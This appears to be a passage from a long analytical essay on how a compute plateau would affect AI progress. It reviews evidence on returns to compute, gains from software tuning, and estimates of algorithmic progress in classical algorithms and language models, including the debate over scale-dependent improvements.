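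The BP estimate is harder to believe. In the model, a tenfold increase in compute raises the drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, while at constant compute the rate falls by 14 points a year as easy sites run out. BP's compute grew about 70 percent a year, which would raise the rate by 10 points a year. Over two decades, compute would add about 200 points and the loss of easy sites would subtract nearly 300, but a success rate can only range from 0 to 100 percent.

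Weather and Go provide better evidence. Before NOAA buys a computer fast enough to do more calculation in time for the forecast, it tests whether running the forecast model for longer improves the results. Thompson and colleagues rely more on such experiments than on their statistics to argue that compute causes the improvement. But the stricter test found a significant effect only for forecasts three days ahead, not for four to seven days. The researchers reply that this test detects only immediate effects, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. The Go estimate barely changed in the stricter test.

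### Linear gains from exponential compute

The shape of the relationship between compute and forecast error matters more for a plateau than the exact shares do. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by roughly the same amount, so steady progress needed exponential growth in compute. NOAA's compute grew 51 percent a year, or tenfold every 5.6 years, and each tenfold increase cut the three-day error by a third of a degree. At 10 percent growth a year, the same reduction would take 24 years. If NOAA instead added a fixed amount of compute each year, each further third of a degree would take ten times as long as the last.

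Falling prices hid this cost for decades. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so buyers got far more compute for each dollar every year. Without cheaper chips, ten times the compute costs ten times the money. Thompson and colleagues expect few users to pay exponentially more for improvements of constant size, but chess and Go teams did so for short periods. Spending on chess computers peaked around the matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. Spending on Go peaked in 2008 and again in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AI developers have sustained a similar rise in spending for longer, and a plateau might begin when their investors decide that the next milestone is not worth ten times the price of the last.

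Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four. Measured in odds, chess programs improved exponentially as compute grew exponentially, and the returns look less meagre. Forecast error in degrees is not on a logarithmic scale, so the same conversion does not apply to it. When applying the finding to AI, the choice of measure can make the same slowdown look mild or severe.

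In MIT News' *Q&A* about the study, Thompson said that users had to keep redesigning their algorithms to exploit 10 or 100 times more compute, and that much of their ingenuity went into this. A plateau would free that effort for other purposes. He doubts that other kinds of innovation could make up the loss in many applications, because the gains from Moore's law were so large. The study cannot settle that point, because it covers years in which compute kept growing and so shows little about what the same people would have invented without the growth.

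### What tuning can recover

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that transistors cannot shrink much further and that the best remaining opportunities lie in software, algorithms and hardware design. Three of them explain why software is often inefficient in IEEE Spectrum's *Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law*. While processors kept getting faster, programmers saved their own time by adapting general-purpose code to new problems. If each layer of adapted code is 80 percent as efficient as a custom solution, a program with twenty layers runs at about 1 percent of the possible speed (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01).

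The group's best-known example is multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Tao Schardl, a member of the group, teaches a version of it, and his *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) lists the running time after each improvement.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
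| C with loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

All the versions do the same arithmetic, but the first takes almost six hours and the last less than half a second. Python is slow because its interpreter decodes each instruction every time it runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program in advance. Reordering the loops changes only the order in which the program reads the matrices. It helps because the processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together, so a program that reads along the rows usually finds the next number already in the cache. Dividing the matrices into blocks small enough to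 fit in the cache helps for a similar reason. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Better use of a single core made the program 385 times as fast, and using multiple cores and vector instructions made it a further 138 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain needed no parallel hardware.

Starting from plain Python inflates the speedup. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), which made a similar comparison, warned that it gives very exaggerated results because Python is completely unsuited to the task. Most people who multiply matrices in Python call a library that specialists have already tuned. Intel's library took 0.41 seconds in Schardl's table, about the same as the best handwritten version.

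Code tuned for one machine can run poorly on a newer one. Schardl moved the example to a machine whose theoretical peak was about 5.5 times as high. The version with compiler-chosen vector instructions took 0.88 seconds, up from 0.70 seconds on the old machine, and used 3.4 percent of the new peak. Schardl then rewrote the innermost part by hand, which cut the time to 0.052 seconds and raised usage to 58 percent of the peak. As with multicore chips after 2005, programmers had to redesign the program to make it much faster on the new chip.

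Gains from tuning are also limited. A program at 58 percent of peak can speed up by at most another factor of 1.7 on the same machine, unless it can be made to do less arithmetic. Schardl and his co-authors warn in IEEE Spectrum that the gains can be sporadic and uneven, and that a company may learn how large they are only after it has paid for the programmers' time. They note that Google and Amazon already invest in tuning because small savings add up across huge data centres.

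Leading AI laboratories have an even stronger reason to save compute. OpenAI's compute bill is heading for $50 billion in 2026, so a 1 percent saving would be worth about $500 million. Laboratories have therefore probably made most of the easy gains in matrix multiplication. The inefficiencies left to remove during a plateau are likely to be in less polished parts of their systems, such as the code for small experiments, because few researchers bother to optimise an experiment that they expect to run once.

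### How fast classical algorithms improved

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, which tuning alone cannot do. Claims about their progress used to rest on a few favourable examples. One is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. The first method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and a later one takes about n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement, compared with about 30,000-fold for hardware over 30 years, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024), a US body that promotes computing research. All of the progress on this problem came between 1977 and 1982.

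To replace such examples with a broad sample, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They sorted algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the growth in the number of steps as the problem gets larger, in the worst case. For a family that improved over t years, the yearly rate is

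(steps of the first algorithm / steps of the latest)^(1/t) − 1.

If researchers take 30 years to get from n² steps to n × log₂ n, the new method needs a hundredth of the steps for a thousand items, an average improvement of 17 percent a year. For a million items it needs about one fifty-thousandth, or 43 percent a year. Because the same discovery gives a larger speedup on larger problems, Sherry and Thompson reported results for three problem sizes and compared them with the growth of processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

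| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly by moving from exponential-time algorithms to non-exponential ones. The median family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. Hardware improved smoothly, while algorithms improved in rare, large jumps that nobody could plan around.

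Progress in algorithms was slowing well before processors stalled. Researchers found better algorithms for 34 percent of the known families in the 1970s, and the rate fell in later decades. Some families already had the best possible algorithm, and in others the easy ideas may have run out. Sherry and Thompson excluded approximate methods, which researchers may have moved to, and parallel versions of existing algorithms, which took much of the effort after 2005. Their figures therefore describe only part of the field's response to the stall, and that part matters less for neural networks, which give approximate answers by design.

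### The AI-found algorithms of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems made progress on several of the classical problems that had gone unsolved longest, including how fast large matrices can be multiplied. Researchers found a slightly faster method in 2024, but Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) described the gains of recent decades as fairly modest. The exponent, the power of N that gives the number of operations needed to multiply two N-by-N matrices, had fallen from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25), and in November it proved that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

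An internal Anthropic model produced another of these results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a simpler and stronger version. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Theorists had assumed that the exponents in the running times, 2 and 3, could not be lowered, and had built many other results on that assumption. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. In November OpenAI also settled how many operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The number is about n × √(log n), down from n × log n, according to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026).

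These results weaken the case for predicting future progress from the slow progress of earlier decades. Some of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson found had not improved may have stalled because searching for new ideas took too much work. During a hardware plateau, though, AI systems that search for algorithms would compete for compute with training runs and users.

### Why a better exponent need not make a program faster

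An exponent describes what happens as problems grow without limit, but real problems are finite. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if each step takes the same time. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the smaller exponent to halve the steps. The Fourier result saves more in practice, but at most a factor of about 4.5 for a million data points.

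Matrix multiplication looks far more promising at first. With 4,096 rows, as in Schardl's example, N³ divided by N^2.25 is 512. But exponents leave out the constant in front, the fixed number by which the power of N is multiplied. If the new method's constant is r times that of the ordinary method, the new method needs fewer operations only when

N > r^(4/3).

A constant 1,000 times as large puts the break-even point at 10,000 rows, which is within the range that large neural networks use. With a constant a million times as large, it rises to 100 million rows, and a single matrix of that size would fill 80 petabytes. Earlier record-holders, the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method and its successors, have constants so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program based on them. Such cases seem to be exceptions, since constants had hardly grown in the 65 percent of algorithm families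 where Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps.

Programmers do use an older method, published by Strassen in 1969. It splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, which gives an exponent of 2.81. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* tested a program that applies a few rounds of Strassen's method and then switches to the ordinary one. On whole numbers, it ran 8 to 30 times faster than NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical computing. On floating-point numbers, which neural networks mostly use, it had no advantage. Five rounds would save only about half of the multiplications, so most of the speedup on whole numbers must have come from something else, probably better use of the cache.

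Counting operations also leaves out the time a processor spends moving data. Schardl wrote two versions of the innermost part of his program, and the one that loaded data from memory half as often ran slower, taking 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. It was slower because it relied on instructions that rearrange numbers inside the processor, which only one part of that chip could carry out. A new matrix method for AI would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because AI chips have circuits laid out for the ordinary method. The new method would have to save enough arithmetic to make up for running on that hardware, unless chip makers built hardware that suits it.

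## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published AI models

AI researchers judge algorithmic progress by results, because neural networks give approximate answers to tasks whose difficulty nobody can measure exactly. For matrix multiplication, by contrast, theorists can count the steps in a method.

### From a graph to a yearly rate

The simplest method is to plot every model that reaches a chosen test score, with release date on one axis and the logarithm of training compute on the other. The slope of a line through the models that needed the least compute gives the yearly fall. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so halving every 8 months means falling by a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 a year.

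*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early estimate for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown retrained published networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network, and counted the operations this took. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months, or efficiency grew 1.7 times a year. The estimate depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 times. The method also measures progress only after a network first reaches the chosen accuracy, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems.

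For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word in a fixed set of Wikipedia and newspaper texts. Larger models and more training data both reduce the loss, and the equation lets each become more effective as the years pass:

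loss = A / (N^α × e^(r × t)) + B / (D^β × e^(s × t)).

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), D is the amount of training data, and t is the time in years. The other values come from the fit. On the central estimates, a year of progress had the same effect as 6 percent more parameters (e^(r/α) ≈ 1.06) and 2.5 times as much data (e^(s/β) ≈ 2.5). Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so together these are equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute.

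Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Only the combined rate is reliable, because the separate rates for parameters and data could each be zero.

The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from this study, which extended its yearly rate over 2014–2023. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold in that period. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between two models in their data. The 22,000 figure is also sensitive to the rate. A halving every 8 months for nine years gives a gain of about 11,600-fold, and a halving every 7.5 months gives nearly twice that.

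### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers found faster progress, mostly by using benchmark scores and more recent models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 0.55 points. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + q,

where q stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They then tracked q among the most capable models. It rose by about 0.30 points a year and k was about 0.17, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.30/0.17) ≈ 6 a year. Their range runs from 1 to 50.

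Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, gave a broader estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. It includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or teaches it to reason. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He relied on judgement rather than a regression because companies publish too little about post-training compute to fit a trend.

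The price of running a model gives another measure of algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins, and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining decline, due to better algorithms, was about a factor of 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same work for a factor of 3.2 a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

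*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest of these estimates, based on models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Main training run of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
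| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training of the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Running open models | 3× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Scher (2025) | Training to match an earlier model | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's number is so high partly because he measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat a result already achieved, rather than frontier progress, which is how much better methods improve the best models for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the original model and the one that matches it both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison that nobody has made, such as how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with the compute of 2018.

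Scher took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and set thresholds five points apart. For each threshold, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. The median line showed the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave a factor of 57. His overall guess, after considering other research, is a factor of 20. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released 7.5 months after its predecessor, performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40 times a year. But it also produced much longer answers and cost more to run, so extra inference offset some of the saving in training.

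Individual lines gave rates from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. The extreme rates come from pairs of models that happened to be released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over 12 months, that fivefold reduction would imply a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million times a year.

One commenter objected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44 times a year, the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. A harder objection to answer was that developers increasingly tune models to popular benchmarks, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are. Scher and the commenter still agreed that 3 times a year is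 too low for catch-up progress.

Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can use the leading model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability but does not let a developer surpass it with the compute the larger model used. During a plateau, the compute needed to match existing capabilities could therefore keep falling for some time after the best models had stopped improving quickly, and an observer who tracked only catch-up would notice the slowdown late.

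### Separating compute from better methods

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute. A regression has to divide the improvement between the two, and small errors in that division have large effects on the estimate of algorithmic progress.

On the 2025 capability scale, the estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k, the number of points gained for each unit increase in ln(compute). The most capable models gained about 0.55 points a year. If their training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, ln(compute) rose by 1.5 a year. With k = 0.17, compute accounts for about 0.25 points and better methods for the remaining 0.30, which gives the central estimate of e^(0.30/0.17) ≈ 6 times a year. Meta's three model families gave different values of k. With 0.20, from Llama 2, methods account for only 0.25 points, and progress is e^(0.25/0.20) ≈ 3.5 times a year. With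 0.12, from Llama 3.1, they account for 0.37 points, and progress is about 22 times a year. A lower k raises the estimate both because it leaves more improvement for methods to explain and because it makes each point equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out another weakness in the 2024 regression. It treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, although some have better methods and data than others. Ho accepts that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

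The equations also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some methods help more at larger scale, growth in compute alone will show up in the estimates as algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this effect accounts for most of the measured gain.

### How much of the progress is better data

Most of these studies count any fall in training compute as algorithmic progress, including falls that come from better training data. The 2024 regression could not separate the effect of cleaner data from that of using the same data more efficiently. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounted for the larger share. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages but now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models. They also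 buy training data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to a large web collection filtered by a trained classifier. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

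At the largest scale tested, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains gives 44, but the 2025 recipe on 2025 data was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on 2019 data, an average gain of 1.57 times a year.

Patel and Han's estimate is well below the threefold yearly improvement found in earlier work, and they give several reasons. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about fifty million times less than the run behind Grok 4, so methods that help only at scale would not show up. They also left out synthetic data and improvements in running costs. They suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

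Laboratories can filter text without a larger training run, but filtering is a limited way to keep progress going during a plateau. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can only remove bad text from that archive. Laboratories would need new sources, such as paid experts or synthetic data, neither of which the experiment tested. Testing a new filter also takes many trial runs, which would use compute needed for other experiments.

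### Byrnes's critique

In his essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides "algorithmic progress" into five categories, which he argues behave differently. He says that he is not an expert and has never trained a large language model.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the learning algorithm | The transformer (the design behind modern language models), mixture of experts | Less than 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to model sizes |
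| Handling longer texts | Versions of the transformer that need less memory | Important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster code | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Large, but he has no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

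Byrnes considers it a coincidence that three estimates are similar: the halving every 8 months, the 3 times a year from the price study, and a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He attributes the first mainly to the one-time switch to the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, and the second mainly to distillation. The third would mean a 16,000-fold gain if it had held for seven years, which he finds implausible, and he suspects double counting. For example, when a laboratory buys more chips, it may be able to use only 40 percent of their peak speed, down from 60 percent, until its engineers fix the problem. Someone who counts that fix as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, counts part of the improvement twice.

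Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained to match GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), tuning (2.5) and better data (8). He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

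Several readers disagreed with parts of the essay, and Byrnes revised it in response:

- One reader collected figures for how much of their chips' peak speed large training runs had used. These went from 30 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent in 2024, so tuning had mostly kept pace with larger clusters and added little. Byrnes now makes the same point himself.
- The same reader listed 15 recent techniques that Byrnes's main source had not tested. One of them, a training method called Muon, may be worth a factor of two by itself. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5 times to 10 times. A reply from the researchers behind that source explained that they had covered only the years up to 2023.
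- Another reader argued that reasoning and human feedback do belong under efficiency, because they let a small model match a larger one that lacks them.
- A third doubted that the 2024 regression had confused scale with progress. It includes many models from different years with similar compute, and if the later ones were no better, the fit should have found no progress. The same reader granted that compute and time are so closely linked in the data that the result is very noisy.

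Later evidence supports Byrnes on tuning. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) found that almost all of the speedup in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible came from doing fewer operations. In a newsletter published shortly after the essay, Ho also accepts that data and scale explain much of his own earlier estimates.

He disagrees about the total and thinks that, whatever the causes, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen severalfold each year. The dispute matters because a plateau would affect the categories differently. Hardware tuning has a ceiling that developers would approach sooner if they stopped buying new kinds of chip, but a new way of training could in principle appear at any time.

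### Progress without growing compute

The 2025 capability scale seems to imply that models trained with constant compute would keep improving at a little over half the recent pace, if better methods add 0.30 of the total gain of 0.55 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the first of these figures, the gain at constant training compute, at between 0.1 and 0.5 points a year.

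But that rate comes from years when compute was growing quickly. Laboratories used the extra chips to test ideas as well as to train larger models, and their staff grew by roughly 140 percent a year after ChatGPT, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A regression on released models can estimate how much methods improved, but not how many of those improvements researchers would have found with fewer experiments, or how many would have been worth using in smaller training runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the apparent gains would probably have been much smaller without the growth in compute if most of them came from methods that work better at scale.

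The closest thing to a test so far is the year before Ho wrote, when capabilities rose although training compute grew little. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Progress can therefore continue for a while without larger training runs. But OpenAI's total compute was still growing, so this resembles a cap on single runs rather than a fixed stock of chips. We also can't tell from released models how the older methods would have performed with the same compute as the newer ones. Researchers have to train both at several scales to find out.

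## Controlled experiments on whether better algorithms need more compute

To compare two methods fairly, researchers use each to train models of several sizes on the same data, and record how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. The old method's compute divided by the new method's is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. Because the gain can vary with scale, it is better written as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the old method with compute C.

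An algorithmic improvement is scale-invariant if it saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and scale-dependent if that fraction grows with scale. A scale-invariant method that halves the compute needed will do so whether or not compute keeps growing. A scale-dependent method that halves it today might save 90 percent at a larger scale, but nobody would reach that scale if compute stopped growing.

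The difference comes from how loss falls as compute grows. For a well-tuned language model it roughly follows a power law,

loss = E + a × C^(−α),

where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable, and a and α depend on the method. Setting the losses of the old and new methods equal and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new).

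If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with each larger model trained, even without further inventions.

### Taking a modern model apart

Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and five colleagues measured both kinds of improvement for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measuring how much worse the model performed. After every swap, they retuned the learning rate (the size of each training step). They then counted the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

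| Part of the model | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model rescales its internal numbers | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87× |
| Rule for updating the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| How the model represents word order | Fixed waves | Rotations | 1.44× |
| Function applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| How the rescaling works | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
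| Schedule for the learning rate | Three common choices | | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. When the team reverted four parts at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer, the predicted difference, from multiplying the individual gains, was 3.55 times, but the measured difference was 1.33 times. They then compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time. The predicted difference was 21.7 times and the measured difference was 7.9 times. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T, so the swap makes the new engine look better than it is.

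The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. Curves fitted across many model sizes gave 1.33 for the four reverted parts and 7.9 for the LSTM. Individual training runs gave 2.7 for the four parts, which is much closer to the prediction, and 5.9 for the LSTM.

Progress at this scale was modest, even with generous allowances for improvements the team did not test. The team used estimates from other research of a 3-fold gain from better data, 2-fold from mixture of experts (models that activate only some of their parts for each input) and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold. The gain estimated from published models, 22,000-fold, is about 290 times as large.

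### A gap that widens with compute

The team tested whether scale explained the missing factor. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted the power law to each family. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The small difference between the two Transformers suggests that most refinements since 2017 are close to scale-invariant. Between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, whose exponents differ more, f(C) grows as C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

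To reconstruct progress up to 2023, the team extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its estimate of a typical large training budget that year. The reconstruction has three factors:

- Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer gives 352 times.
- Correcting the balance between model size and training data gives 3.7 times.
- Scale-invariant improvements, including the allowance for mixture of experts, give 2.6 times.

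The product is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of it and the two scale-dependent changes together for 88 percent. The team attributes the 6.5-fold gap between its total and 22,000 to data selection, errors in the exponents or many small innovations it left out.

The correction to model sizes involved no new design, and it mattered little until training runs became very large. In 2020, a group at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow at similar rates. By the formula in the appendix of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain from switching is about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7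 times at the 2023 budget and 18 times at 10²⁴.

Older summaries of this research quote higher total gains. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930 times. Articles by Epoch AI and Forethought cite totals above 20,000, partly because they use a larger budget of about 10²³ FLOP. The total depends heavily on the details of the fit, but the finding that most of the gain came from scale-dependent changes has held through these revisions.

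### Why the baseline matters

An improvement that grows with compute can look like a series of new inventions. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, and change nothing else. The series appears to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute. It shows no progress compared with ordinary Transformers trained with the same compute, because its gain over them stays at 2 times. Both measurements are correct, and the team calls this reference dependence.

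The formula for f(C) gives nearly the same result. If compute grows fivefold a year and the gap grows as C^0.28, the apparent gain over the LSTM rises by a factor of 5^0.28 ≈ 1.57 each year. If compute stopped growing, the gain over either baseline would stop rising until somebody found a better method.

Using an earlier version of the totals, Forethought estimated that with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithmic progress would have been about half its actual speed. Nearly all of the remaining progress came from the one-time switch to the Transformer. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law.

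### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a model that Nvidia released in 2017. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 depends on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI points out. Over that distance, small errors in the slope change the result greatly. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The upper end is above the 22,000-fold gain that the team set out to explain. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress across the whole range.

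The LSTM's slope could also be wrong because nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large Transformers. Researchers believed for years that SGD was much worse than newer optimisers for training Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. Similar effort might improve the LSTM. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every model. Earlier research found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make better use of long passages, so the experiments may understate the Transformer's advantage.

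The team ran no experiments on data. It allowed for a 3-fold gain from better data, based on a comparison of older web collections, but the same comparison found a 10-fold gain for one newer collection. Patel and Han later measured a 12-fold gain from newer data in small models. Better data could raise the total at small scale, where the experiments found little progress. It might help less at large scale, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps small runs but harms large ones.

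Mixture of experts is the most disputed item. The team treated its gain as a constant factor of 2, based on a handful of earlier studies. Forethought points to two other studies that found larger gains that grow with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the 2023 total to about 11,800-fold, and using 20 would raise it past 22,000-fold. If either study is right, progress depends even more on scale. The example of reference dependence would also change, because mixture-of-experts models would then improve relative to ordinary Transformers as well.

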